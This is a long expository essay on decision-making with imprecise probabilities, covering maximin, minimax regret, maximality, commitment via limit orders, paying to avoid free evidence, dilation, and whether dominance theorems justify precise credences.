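The proof has to change for minimax regret, because an option's shortfall isn't linear in the probabilities. Suppose again that the credal set consists of finitely many functions, p₁ to pₖ, and all their averages. A lottery's largest shortfall occurs on one of p₁ to pₖ, because its shortfall on an average of functions is at most the average of its shortfalls on them.

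Now give the functions weights w₁ to wₖ that add up to 1. If B(p) is the highest expected utility available on p, the weighted shortfall of a lottery m is

w₁[B(p₁) − EU(m, p₁)] + … + wₖ[B(pₖ) − EU(m, pₖ)].

The weighted shortfall is linear in the weights, so the minimax theorem applies. The theorem gives least favourable weights for which the minimax regret choice has the smallest weighted shortfall. The B terms are the same for every lottery, so this choice also has the highest weighted expected utility. It therefore maximizes expected utility under the averaged function w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ, which is in the credal set because the set is convex.

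In the example, minimax regret chooses the lottery with a 71% chance of the bet on X, which falls short of the best option by 24.8 at both ends of the range. The least favourable weights are about 0.71 on the function that gives X a probability of 0.1 and 0.29 on the one that gives it 0.9. The weighted average of these functions gives X a probability of 1/3. The lottery has no regret on that function, because no available option is worth more. In general, an option has no regret on a function on which it is best, so the regret of a choice is lowest, rather than highest, on the function that supports it.

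Both results also follow from the earlier theorem that maximality and E-admissibility coincide under these assumptions. Neither maximin nor minimax regret can choose a lottery that another lottery beats on every function, because the other would have a higher minimum and a smaller maximum shortfall.

### Preferring a coin flip to either bet

Kaarel still maintained that the rules don't amount to precise maximization if we look at preferences between options, not just the option chosen from one menu. Suppose that both bets win 100 and p(X) again ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Each bet has a minimum expected value of 10, while a fair coin flip between them is worth 50 on every probability function. Adding 1 to each bet whatever happens raises their minimums only to 11, so maximin prefers the flip to either improved bet.

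No precise maximizer has both preferences. If their probability for X is r, the improved bets are worth 100r + 1 and 100(1 − r) + 1, which average 51. At least one bet is therefore worth 51 or more, and the maximizer prefers it to the flip. A maximin chooser would still prefer the flip if we added 39 to each bet, so the mismatch also occurs with larger improvements.

Unlike maximality, maximin leaves no gaps in preference, because it ranks all options by their minimum expected utility. But it violates independence, since it can rank a lottery between two options above both of them, which an expected utility maximizer never does. Economists call a preference for known chances over unknown ones ambiguity aversion.

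Minimax regret gives different preferences. When the only options are the flip and the improved bet on X, it selects the bet, because the bet's maximum regret is 39 (when p(X) is 0.1) and the flip's is 41 (when p(X) is 0.9). With two options, no lotteries, and payoffs that depend only on X, the rule always favours the option that is better at the midpoint of the range.

But no single probability function, including the midpoint, fits all its choices from larger menus. With the unequal bets, it chooses a lottery that is best only if p(X) is 1/3. If we replace the bet against X with a sure payment of 45, it chooses a lottery with a 56% chance of the bet on X, which is best only if p(X) is 0.45.

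### Choosing as if precise

Each of maximin's preferences for the flip over an improved bet fits some probability function, but no single function fits both. Yet if a coin will determine which improved bet is available and the person plans for both cases, maximin chooses to take the improved bet in each case, because that plan averages 51 whether or not X occurs. The two preferences that together conflict with precise maximization then don't affect the choice.

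Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, makes this point in general. A "Waldian", Kuzmics's name for someone who follows Wald's approach to statistical decisions, may have preferences that conflict with expected utility but always chooses as if maximizing it. This is true even under the minmax rule that Wald proposed in 1945. The University of Graz lists a 2013 version of the paper titled *A rational ambiguity averse person will never display her ambiguity aversion*.

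The result requires that the person can randomize and can commit to the outcome, as *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) makes explicit. In the paper's example, one urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another holds 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. A bet on white wins 49% of the time. Flipping a coin to choose between betting on green and betting on yellow wins 50% of the time, whatever the second urn contains. But if the coin selects green, the person has a bet with an unknown chance of winning. If they are ambiguity-averse, they will want to flip again, and the same will happen after every flip. They may end up betting on white instead.

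Kuzmics and colleagues tested in a laboratory whether commitment matters. Some participants could choose only between the three colours. Others had a fourth option, in which a third party would toss the coin and the experimenters would place the bet. Among participants given no further explanation, 45% of the first group and 37% of the second bet on white, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other participants first watched two short videos, one showing that the coin flip wins half the time whichever colour the ball is, and the other showing that its chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. Of these participants, 58% of those without the fourth option bet on white, compared with 23% of those with it.

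This is roughly what maximin predicts for people who understand the problem, though the researchers decided to compare the two groups only after seeing the data. The 23% are harder to explain, since they turned down an option with a better chance of winning whatever the urn contained. Their choice lowered their chance of winning by only one percentage point, so some may not have cared.

A plan can also contain a hedge without a coin. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) told participants that they would see two balls drawn with replacement from the unknown urn. Before the draws, participants had to specify a bet for each of the four possible results. Green followed by yellow is as likely as yellow followed by green, whatever the urn contains, so the order of the colours works like a fair coin. When the colours differ, a person who bets on green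 after one order and on yellow after the other wins half the time, whereas a person who bets on white after either order wins only 49% of the time.

A maximin chooser who considers every composition of the urn possible would therefore never plan to bet on white. But 18 of the 27 participants chose dominated plans. Thirteen of them planned to bet on white after either mixed result and otherwise on the colour drawn twice. Many people who avoid unknown chances evidently don't follow maximin when they choose between plans.

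Others do seem to combine their choices. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) offered participants bets on the colour of a chip drawn from one of two bags. One bag held one red and one blue chip. The other had unknown contents but paid slightly more. When participants made a single choice, about half preferred the known bag. When they made a choice for each colour and a die determined which one counted, only 25% to 29% consistently preferred it, including in versions with more choices. With the die, choosing the unknown bag for both colours gives an even chance of the larger prize, whatever the bag contains. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated their choices as a single problem.

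### Seeing the price before trading

In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) apply the same reasoning to financial markets. An investor who cares only about expected gain may buy or sell up to one unit of an asset that will be worth 1 if X occurs and −1 if it doesn't. The price may be negative, in which case the seller pays the buyer to take the asset.

If the investor has a precise probability for X that doesn't depend on the price, the asset's expected value is 2p(X) − 1. They buy at any lower price and sell at any higher one, so not trading can be best only at that price. If the investor instead uses maximin and p(X) ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, the expected value ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. At any price in between, buying might lose money in expectation and so might selling, so the investor does neither. Economists have used this kind of refusal to trade to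 explain why many people own no shares.

The result is very different if the investor must give instructions before seeing the price. A limit order is an instruction to trade only at certain prices, and Greinecker and Kuzmics let it specify any permitted amount for each price. Suppose every price from −1 to 1 is equally likely and the price gives no information about X. The table compares an order that copies what the maximin investor does when the price is known with one that switches from buying to selling at a price of 0.

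| | Order with a no-trade range | Order with a cut-off at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Price from −1 to −0.5 | Buy | Buy |
| Price from −0.5 to 0 | Don't trade | Buy |
| Price from 0 to 0.5 | Don't trade | Sell |
| Price from 0.5 to 1 | Sell | Sell |
| Expected gain if X | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Expected gain if not X | 0.375 | 0.5 |

The cut-off order does better by 0.125 in both states. It has a 25% chance of making an extra purchase, at an average price of −0.25, and a 25% chance of making an extra sale, at an average price of 0.25. Because the extra purchases and sales are equally likely, the asset's final value cancels out, leaving an expected gain of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 from the difference in price. Maximin therefore chooses the cut-off order, as would a precise maximizer with a probability of 0.5 for X.

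Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that this holds beyond the simple example, even if the investor is averse to risk and unsure how prices relate to final values. If a limit order isn't best on any probability function, some other limit order is better on every model of the market that the investor considers possible. So an ambiguity-averse investor who trades through limit orders is indistinguishable from a precise maximizer with the same attitude to risk.

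This conclusion holds even without coin tosses, because the investor can use the price to randomize. For instance, an investor who wants to buy half the time when the price is near −0.2 could buy only when the price's last digit is even. If prices come in steps too coarse for this, an investor who isn't risk-seeking can trade half the amount instead.

An investor can also refuse to trade without being imprecise. If a precise investor thinks the market is efficient, so that the asset's expected value given any price equals that price, they have no reason to trade at any price.

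### Why committing in advance makes the difference

Suppose the price turns out to be −0.2. The cut-off order buys, but an investor who applies maximin at this point would rather cancel it. The asset's expected value could be as low as −0.5, so buying has a minimum expected gain of −0.3, while cancelling guarantees 0. Selling at 0.2 would have the same minimum as buying at −0.2. Yet when the two prices are equally likely, an order that buys at −0.2 and sells at 0.2 has an expected gain of 0.2 on every function.

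Buying does worst when X is unlikely and selling does worst when X is likely, so no function is the worst for both. For any two options f and g,

min over p of [½EU(f, p) + ½EU(g, p)] ≥ ½ min over p of EU(f, p) + ½ min over p of EU(g, p).

The left side uses one worst function for the whole plan, while the right side uses a separate worst function for each part. Before the price is known, the investor compares plans by the left side, so the sale offsets the risk of the purchase. Once the investor sees the price, only one of the trades is still possible, and maximin evaluates it by its own worst function. A precise maximizer uses the same function on both sides, so the two sides are equal and the best plan is to make the best trade at each price.

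Game theorists have found the same split. By Kuhn's theorem, it makes no difference whether expected utility maximizers who remember their earlier moves randomize over complete plans or at each move. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber 2014) gives an example in which this equivalence fails for players who use maximin and update every probability function in their set.

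The change of mind is not unique to maximin. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider anyone with complete and transitive preferences who would rather bet on or against a fair coin landing heads than on or against a more ambiguous proposition. They prove that such a person now prefers some bet to another, but knows that they will no longer prefer it once they learn whether the two propositions have the same truth value. The proof assumes only that the person ignores states they have ruled out, and doesn't depend on how they represent their uncertainty.

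A limit order avoids the problem by making the investor's later opinion irrelevant. Greinecker and Kuzmics therefore describe it as a commitment device, which a precise maximizer doesn't need. An investor could also carry out the plan they would have made before seeing the price. They would then trade like a precise maximizer even without limit orders, but what they do at a given price would depend on how the decision arose. At −0.2, an investor who had considered all possible prices beforehand would buy, while one with the same beliefs who had only faced that one price could refuse.

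## Will a decision maker with imprecise probabilities pay to avoid free information?

Maximin can require a decision maker to pay to avoid free information, while maximality and E-admissibility can permit the payment but never require it. A decision maker has a reason to avoid information if seeing it would make them abandon a good plan, as when an investor would cancel a good order on seeing the price. Someone who maximizes expected utility with precise probabilities has no reason to pay, because looking at free information before choosing never lowers their expected utility.

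### Good's theorem

I. J. Good proved the result about precise maximizers in 1967, in answer to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose the horse Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything we know about the race. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why we should prefer to base our bets on the second. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's answer in an unpublished note by Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Savage's 1954 book.

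Evidence is free in Good's sense if it costs nothing and leaves the options and their utilities unchanged. Let E₁ to Eₜ be the possible answers, and let v(f, k) be the probability of Eₖ times the expected utility of option f given Eₖ. The sum of these terms over all the answers is f's expected utility before the person learns anything. A person who chooses without the evidence must take one option whatever the answer would have been, so the best they can expect is

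max over f in A of [v(f, 1) + … + v(f, t)].

A person who looks first can choose a different option for each answer, and can expect

[max over f in A of v(f, 1)] + … + [max over f in A of v(f, t)].

The second amount is never smaller than the first, because each of its terms is at least as large as the matching term for the option the person would have taken without looking. It is larger unless one option is best after every answer that has positive probability.

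Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give a simple example. A fair coin selects one of two urns, one full of black marbles and the other of white. A bet on drawing black wins 3 or loses 1, so it is worth 1 to someone who doesn't know which urn the coin selected. Someone who finds out first will bet only if it is the black urn, and can expect 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. They may still be disappointed, since half the time they learn that the bet is worthless, but the theorem concerns what they expect before they look.

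Some information that costs no money isn't free in this sense. Learning who committed the murder in a detective novel, for example, spoils the book and so changes the utility of reading it. Good's theorem also assumes that the person is certain they will update by conditionalization, the standard rule that sets a proposition's new probability to its old probability given the evidence. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that even a maximizer with precise probabilities can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information if they are unsure they will update this way.

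### How every answer can widen the range

With a credal set, a person's probabilities can become less precise whatever the evidence turns out to be. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that this effect, called dilation, conflicts with Good's result.

Suppose a coin is fair, and an unrelated proposition X has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. After the coin lands, but before the person sees it, someone offers to tell them whether the statement "heads if and only if X" is true. If r is the probability of X on some function in the credal set, that function gives the four possible combinations these probabilities:

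| | X | Not X |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | r/2 | (1 − r)/2 |
| Tails | r/2 | (1 − r)/2 |

The statement is true if the coin landed heads and X is true, or if it landed tails and X is false. These two cases have a total probability of 1/2. Given that the statement is true, the probability of heads is r/2 divided by 1/2, which is r. Given that it is false, the probability of heads is 1 − r. Learning either answer widens the probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

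This apparent mistake is hard to avoid. Someone who learns that the statement is true knows that heads and X are either both true or both false, so they must now give the two the same probability. To keep the probability of heads at 0.5, they would have to change the probability of X to 0.5 as well. But the answer is no evidence about X, because they were equally likely to get it whether or not X was true.

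Suppose the person can take a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 8 on tails. Before they learn anything, its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 under every probability function. If they learn that the statement is true, the expected value is 10r − 8(1 − r) = 18r − 8, which runs from −6.2 to 8.2. If they learn that it is false, the expected value is 10 − 18r, which covers the same range. Under maximin, the person accepts the bet before learning the answer but refuses it afterwards, whichever answer they get. If they foresee this, they value learning at 0 and not learning at 1, so they would pay up to 1 to avoid learning the answer.

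Good's theorem doesn't prevent this, even though it applies to each function in the set. Bradley and Steele explain why by comparing the credal set to a committee whose members want the same things but have different probabilities. A member who thinks X has a probability of 0.9 would bet if the statement is true and refuse if it is false, which is worth 0.5 × 8.2 = 4.1. A member who thinks the probability is 0.1 would do the opposite and expects the same gain. Each would vote to learn the answer if they could make the later choice alone. But the committee will make that choice, and if it uses maximin, it will refuse the bet. Both members foresee this, so they would rather bet now.

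### Payments that a rule requires and payments it permits

After either answer, maximality permits both betting and refusing. Someone who applies it to each choice separately can't predict which they will do, and learning the answer could lead to any of four patterns of behaviour: betting after both answers, after neither, after only the first, or after only the second.

| Behaviour after learning | EU at p(X) = 0.1 | EU at 0.5 | EU at 0.9 |
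|---|---|---|---|
| Bet after either answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bet only if the statement is true | −3.1 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Bet only if the statement is false | 4.1 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bradley and Steele extend maximality, which they call NDS (for "non-dominated set"), to choices like this, whose value depends on what the person will do later. Under the extended rule, one choice rules out another only if, on every probability function, its lowest possible value is above the other's highest possible value. Suppose the person can avoid the answer only by paying 0.5, after which they would bet and expect a net gain of 0.5. Learning the answer might be worth more or less than that, so the rule permits both paying and learning.

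Their main result is that maximality never requires a person to avoid free evidence. For any function p in the credal set, maximality permits whatever option is best on p after a given answer, so the person might choose after learning exactly as a precise maximizer with p would. By Good's theorem, choosing this way is worth at least as much on p as choosing without the evidence. So not learning can't beat learning on p, or on any other function in the set. Bradley and Steele note that the result also holds for E-admissibility.

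However, the extended rule permits surprisingly large payments. In the coin example, it permits a payment of up to 4.1, whereas maximin stops at 1. Someone who pays 4 and then bets has an expected loss of 3 on every probability function. The rule permits this because they could have learned the answer and bet only when the statement was false, which has an expected loss of 3.1 if p(X) is 0.9. Only the danger of their own later choices could justify the payment.

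Someone who uses minimax regret wouldn't pay to avoid the answer in this example. After either answer, refusing the bet could fall short of the better option by as much as 8.2, while betting could fall short by at most 6.2, so they would bet, as they would have done without the answer. Someone who applied maximality to whole policies in advance wouldn't pay either, because betting after either answer has the same results as betting without hearing it and saves the fee.

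### Could another rule do better?

A better rule would never even permit the payment. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities rules it out. They say any such rule must give up either independence or the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. Maximin gives up independence, and they use a 1988 argument of Seidenfeld's to show the consequences.

Suppose a person prefers f to g, but prefers a coin toss between g and h to a coin toss between f and h. If the coin doesn't select h, they may choose between f and g. If they see the result before choosing, they will choose f, so in effect they face the toss between f and h. If they choose beforehand, they can have the toss between g and h, which they prefer. They would therefore pay something to choose before seeing the result. Maximality gives up completeness rather than independence, so it leaves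 the person free to pay or not.

This is a good argument against looking for a better rule among those that rank all options. It is less conclusive about rules that allow gaps in preference, since Bradley and Steele examine only maximality and E-admissibility in detail. They also assume that the person chooses one step at a time and updates every probability function by conditionalization. Someone who always picked as if p(X) were 0.5 would comply with maximality at every step and never pay. This habit needn't be a preference, so it needn't conflict with what Bradley and Steele see as a merit of maximality, that it doesn't invent a preference where the person has none.

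### Is avoiding evidence irrational?

Bradley and Steele describe a conflict between three claims: that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, that imprecise probabilities can be rational, and that every plausible rule for choosing with them sometimes permits such payments. They resolve the conflict by weakening the first claim, so that a rule is at fault only if it sometimes requires avoiding the evidence. This counts against maximin but not maximality.

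For a precise maximizer, the strong and weak versions of the claim are equivalent, because their preferences have no gaps. Good's theorem therefore doesn't favour the strong version, but the intuition behind the theorem does. As Bradley and Steele observe, a sensible person would ignore useless evidence rather than pay to remain ignorant of it. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that someone with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, because this avoids dilation. In the coin example, a person who could be sure of ignoring the answer would never pay to avoid it. The maximin chooser pays because they expect to take the answer into account.

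Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld had already shown, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), that people with imprecise probabilities may in effect pay to avoid free evidence. They also discuss a case in which ignorance is valuable in itself, as it is for the reader of a detective novel. Avoiding information is easy to defend in that case, but the same defense doesn't apply to the coin example, where ignorance only protects the person from a choice they would make later.

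Molinari (2023) suggests in *Trust the Evidence* that we can value evidence in a different sense, by deferring to the opinions we would have if we were better informed. He proves that people with coherent imprecise probabilities do defer to their informed selves. This answers the charge that they don't respect evidence, but it doesn't rule out that they might pay to avoid it.

### The Learning Trap

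Much evidence comes only from acting, and a person can avoid it by doing nothing. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) uses a simulation to examine what the person loses by doing so. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori reproduced the results. The essay was entered in the competition that Thornley won, but Aldred and Tremlett do not list it as a winner or on the shortlist.

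The main simulation has ten projects of unknown value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half of them do harm. Doing nothing is worth exactly 0. At each of 500 steps, an agent either does nothing or chooses a project, and a project yields a noisy reading of its value. Three agents face this problem:

- **The precise agent** draws a random value for each project from its current beliefs, and chooses the project with the highest draw if that is above 0.
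- **The defaulter** has a credal set in which each project's expected value runs from −1.5 to 1.5. It chooses a project only if the lowest expected value is above 0.
- **The free picker** has the same credal set, and picks at random among the options that maximality permits.

Over 300 runs, the precise agent gained about 661 on average and the free picker about 670, a difference small enough to reverse when the random numbers changed. The defaulter never acted and gained nothing. The free picker started with eleven permissible options, had fewer than two on average by step 100, and ended with one.

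The defaulter's result can be worked out without a simulation. Its lowest expected value for every project is −1.5 at the start, so it never tries one and never learns more about them. A precise maximizer who expected −0.1 from each project and looked only one step ahead would also never act, so imprecision isn't essential to this result. Both ignore the value of a trial's information for later choices.

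The free picker's result is more informative, because it shows that a person can respect every gap in their preferences and still learn effectively. Both learning agents also did much better than the defaulter in a harsher version with worse projects, noisier readings and a wider credal set. But the choice of parameters limits what we can conclude. Each reading narrows the range of expected values for a project, from a width of 3 at the start to 0.5 after twenty readings, so dilation never occurs. The readings also measure exactly what matters, and the agent can drop a harmful project at once. More runs would reduce the random error in the averages but wouldn't make these assumptions more realistic. And the precise agent follows a rule of thumb, so an agent that matches it may not match the best precise policy.

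A second simulation removes the feedback and offers two actions with equal and opposite values. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a precise best guess did no better than tossing a coin. This also follows from the set-up, because the guess is unrelated to the truth.

The third model replaces simulation with a calculation. Staying in a familiar field yields 1 per step. Entering an unfamiliar one yields 2 per step if it proves favourable, which has probability p. Otherwise, the person loses 50 and one step's ordinary return, then goes back. Over T steps, exploring is better if

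2Tp + (T − 51)(1 − p) > T,

which simplifies to p > 51/(T + 51). The threshold is 0.84 for 10 steps, 0.34 for 100 and 0.09 for 500. If p could be anything from 0.15 to 0.9, exploring for 500 steps is better on every function, so maximality requires it without any best guess about p.

This is the essay's best argument, but it treats T and the size of the harm as known. With the same range for p, exploring is better on every function only if there are more than 289 steps. Even with 500 steps, it is no longer better on every function if the harm could be 90 instead of 50. DiGiovanni, whose argument the essay criticizes, pointed out in a comment that if our beliefs about how long we have (T) are imprecise enough, we can't say whether the eventual benefits of exploring outweigh the harm it might do first. DiGiovanni added that discovering some new considerations isn't enough, because we would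 need to discover all those that determine whether an action is good or bad overall.

DiGiovanni also denied ever recommending inaction. In reply, dan.pandori accepted that the argument doesn't strongly favour inaction and attributed the remaining disagreement to different views of how much we can learn about the long-term effects of our actions.

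## Do the theorems give a reason to hold a precise probability?

By themselves, the theorems give no reason to hold a precise probability. They show that a person who avoids dominated policies acts as if they were maximizing expected utility with some probability function. But they don't specify which function, or show that it represents the person's beliefs. Getting from behaviour to belief takes a further premise, for example that beliefs are just dispositions to choose, or that the best way to act like a maximizer is to hold a precise probability and reason from it.

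### Behaviour and procedure

A cautious person whose probabilities for rain run from 0.1 to 0.8 can accept both of Elga's bets, which together guarantee a gain of $5. An observer could describe this person as maximizing expected utility with a probability of 0.5 for rain, and the same description would fit someone whose probability is exactly 0.5.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) use this difference to defend imprecision. They accept that a person is disposed to follow dominated strategies if no probability and utility functions fit their behaviour, but deny that this shows how to reach decisions. A person could start from a credal set, find the permitted plans with dynamic strong maximality, and choose between them by maximin, minimax regret or a moral rule. The probability function that fits the chosen plan afterwards may be unrelated to what the person believes.

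Avoiding dominance also constrains beliefs very weakly. Suppose someone has seen a coin land heads on 50 of 100 tosses but still always bets as if heads had a probability of 0.99. No other policy dominates theirs, because theirs is best if heads has that probability. So if the complete class theorem gave us a reason to hold whatever probabilities fit undominated behaviour, it would support 0.99 as much as 0.5. Precise Bayesians don't dispute this, and they rely on other principles to connect probabilities to evidence.

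A better argument from the theorem is that precise maximization is safe. Someone who maximizes expected utility with any probability function that gives every state positive probability knows that their policy isn't dominated, even if they don't know whether that function is the right one. Someone who applies maximality to one choice at a time has no such guarantee. DiGiovanni answers that some imprecise rules, such as maximin, also choose as a precise maximizer would, at least when lotteries are available and the credal set is convex. This answer works if the person applies the rule to whole policies.

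Precise maximization also reliably avoids dominated sequences only if the person keeps using the same probability function. Suppose they estimate the chance of rain afresh for each of Elga's offers, and arrive at 0.7 when offered the bet against rain and 0.3 when offered the bet on it. Each bet then has an expected loss of $2.50, so they refuse both and miss the certain $5 from accepting both, even though they maximized with an exact probability each time. Consistency between choices protects people from dominated sequences, and a plan can also provide that consistency.

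### Which function?

Someone who decides to maximize with a single function still has to choose which one, and different functions recommend different policies. They could choose the one that performs best, and Clifton and DiGiovanni consider several things "performs best" could mean besides avoiding dominance.

Good performance might mean doing well in the long run. For some repeated problems, methods exist whose worst-case regret shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. But these guarantees assume that a person can observe the results they care about and recover from mistakes. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe caused by advanced AI sees only indirect signs of success, and may not get a second attempt.

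It might instead mean having worked well in the past. A good record is a reason to trust a method only if whatever made it work before still applies. Going with your gut may be a good way to judge someone's character and a bad way to pick shares, and we explain the difference by our beliefs about psychology and markets. If those beliefs rested only on the record of our earlier methods, we would face the same question about them.

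A third possibility is that a method performs well if it recommends what already seems right. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that someone who judges actions by their consequences shouldn't also judge a decision rule by whether they like its recommendations. This seems too strict, because our intuitions about particular cases could be evidence that our general principles are mistaken. They are weak evidence, though, about effects thousands of years away.

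Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we need principles that don't depend on performance, such as Occam's razor, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. They accept that imprecise beliefs need such principles too, since avoiding dominance doesn't determine which probability functions belong in a credal set. They favour suspending judgement wherever these principles don't settle a question, but allow that someone who values simplicity might prefer precise Bayesianism as the most direct way to avoid dominated strategies.

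The principle of indifference, which gives equal weight to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish, can produce an exact probability, but the number can depend partly on how the possibilities are described. In a discussion titled *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, one participant imagines a weather forecaster who gives a probability of 10% under some conditions and 40% under others. Having no opinion about which conditions hold, the participant would weight the two equally and settle on 25%. If the forecaster had divided the second set of conditions into two, with a probability of 40% under each, equal weights would have given 30%.

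Bayesians can reply that a prior probability is supposed to represent ignorance, so it needs no supporting evidence. One of DiGiovanni's critics gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. A person may not expect any particular bias, but a probability distribution over the possible biases can still represent their opinion.

This shows that a single probability function can represent some kinds of ignorance, but it does not show that only one function can. The probability that the first two tosses both land heads is 1/3 if every bias is equally likely, and 1/2 if the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both distributions give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, and a person who knows nothing about the coin may have no reason to prefer one to the other.

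DiGiovanni pressed the critic on a harder case, asking what probability to assign to a superintelligence originating on Earth having values close to those of people today in a thousand years' time, and why that number would represent our knowledge better than any other. The critic offered no number and said that they disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The complete class theorem and the Dutch book theorems do not determine who has that burden.

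### Are betting odds beliefs?

If having a probability of 0.5 for X just is being disposed to trade bets on X at 0.5, then anyone with that disposition has that probability. De Finetti is the usual inspiration for this view, but his reason for studying prices was partly practical. According to *Possibilistic inferential models*, he thought that people have degrees of belief but that it is unrealistic to try to elicit them accurately, so he looked at what people do instead. The prices at which someone bets can be good evidence of their degrees of belief without being those degrees of belief.

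C. A. B. Smith, who developed the theory of separate buying and selling prices, also gave an argument for a single number. As *An Ambiguous State Machine* (2025) presents it, a person with an interval of probabilities must act as if they had settled on one value within it, or some combination of bets can guarantee them a loss. For example, someone who pays 0.55 for each side of a bet on X is sure to lose money. But the argument doesn't affect someone with an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 who declines every trade at prices between those values. And someone who settles on 0.5 in order to trade consistently has adopted a price, but may still think the evidence supports 0.45 just as well.

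DiGiovanni describes betting odds as a decision a person derives from their beliefs. *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, an August 2026 essay, quotes a passage in which DiGiovanni also distinguishes degrees of belief from any function that merely rationalizes someone's preferences. On this view, degrees of belief are basic judgements of how plausible the possible outcomes are.

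One critic has tried to show that the probability function that fits a person's behaviour must at least belong to their credal set. The critic argues that the person might have to bet on any question, so a good policy must include odds for every question. Those odds must match the function that fits the rest of the policy, and maximality permits only odds that the credal set supports. DiGiovanni replied with a credal set that has a gap. Suppose the set allows X any probability between 0.2 and 0.49 or between 0.51 and 0.7. Maximality then permits betting on X at odds of 0.5, though the person considers a probability of 0.5 unreasonable.

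The reply works only for credal sets with gaps. If the set is convex and closed and lotteries over policies are available, the earlier theorem shows that every permitted policy is best according to some probability function in the set, so the critic is right about many credal sets. But even then, that function is one of many the person considers reasonable, and carrying out the policy gives them no new evidence for that function.

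### Kaarel's case for one structure

Kaarel thinks the theorems deserve more weight than DiGiovanni gives them. In the 2024 discussion, Kaarel compared the theorems to a big red arrow pointing at expected utility maximization, and said they knew of no similar arrow pointing at maximality. Some maximality rules avoid being dominated, but only if they lead to the same behaviour as a precise maximizer's. Kaarel compared defending maximality on this basis to defending a rule of praying to the Sun and then doing whatever seems auspicious, on the grounds that a few versions of it happen to maximize expected utility.

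The comparison is unfair in one way, because a credal set is supposed to reflect the evidence and a prayer isn't. De Bock also showed that a short list of conditions on choice functions singles out the maximality rules, but violating those conditions need not lead to a loss. Someone who gives up the binary condition to maximize expected utility risks nothing, because precise maximization meets that condition anyway, and someone who gives it up for E-admissibility doesn't thereby choose dominated options. So Kaarel is right that the dominance theorems give maximality no positive support, and the case for it has to come from the case for imprecise beliefs.

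DiGiovanni replied that an argument for expected utility maximization should change what a person does only if it identifies which version to adopt or shows that their current approach forgoes something of value. The theorems do neither for someone who already chooses between policies.

Kaarel also argues, on practical grounds, that if a wise person's actions would look like expected utility maximization, it makes sense to move our thinking some way in that direction. For example, we can use Bayes's rule to diagnose a health problem, or estimate expected values to choose a research project. Nobody can keep a probability for every possible world, and Kaarel agrees that it would be a mistake to try.

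This is good advice where there are statistics on the disease or a record of similar projects. It helps less where any exact figure would be arbitrary. A rough calculation can still be useful then, because it makes a person list the possible results and say how much each would matter. But they can do this as easily with several probability functions as with one.

### The reflective stability theorem

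The April 2026 essay *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* criticizes the complete class theorem for assuming a utility function from the start, and money-pump arguments for assuming that agents want more money. Its own theorem derives expected utility maximization by assuming only, roughly, that an agent who could choose how to behave would choose to behave as it already does.

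The theorem concerns scenarios. Each scenario is a numbered list of actions, and each action leads to a lottery over finitely many outcomes, with known chances. There are two axioms:

- **Consequentialism:** the agent's choice, which may be random, depends only on the list of lotteries. Even an agent that always takes the first action satisfies this.
- **Reflective stability:** suppose the agent is a leader who must appoint a successor, and the successor will then face a scenario drawn with known chances. If some candidate would produce the same lottery over outcomes as the leader in every scenario, the leader's choice must give the same overall chances as appointing that candidate.

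These axioms exclude some behaviour, such as that of a leader who picks a 50% chance of a prize over a 60% chance, but an 80% chance over a 70% chance. The table shows two appointments in which a fair coin determines the successor's scenario.

| What the coin selects between | Candidate who acts like the leader | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or 60%; 80% or 70% | Picks 50% and 80%, average 65% | Picks 50% and 70%, average 60% |
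| 50% or 60%; 70% whatever the successor does | Picks 50%, average 60% | Picks 60%, average 65% |

Reflective stability requires the leader to choose an overall chance of 65% over 60% in the first appointment, and 60% over 65% in the second. But the two lotteries are the same both times, and we can list them in the same order. Consequentialism therefore requires the same choice in both appointments, so a leader with these habits cannot satisfy both axioms.

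The general proof extends this argument. Whenever an agent makes a choice, it turns down certain shifts in the chances of the outcomes, such as ten more percentage points of winning the prize. The example shows that a stable agent can't turn down a shift in one scenario and the opposite shift in another. The essay proves that the set of rejected shifts is convex. The set of opposite shifts is then convex too, and the two sets don't overlap, so a hyperplane separates them, as in the proof of the complete class theorem.

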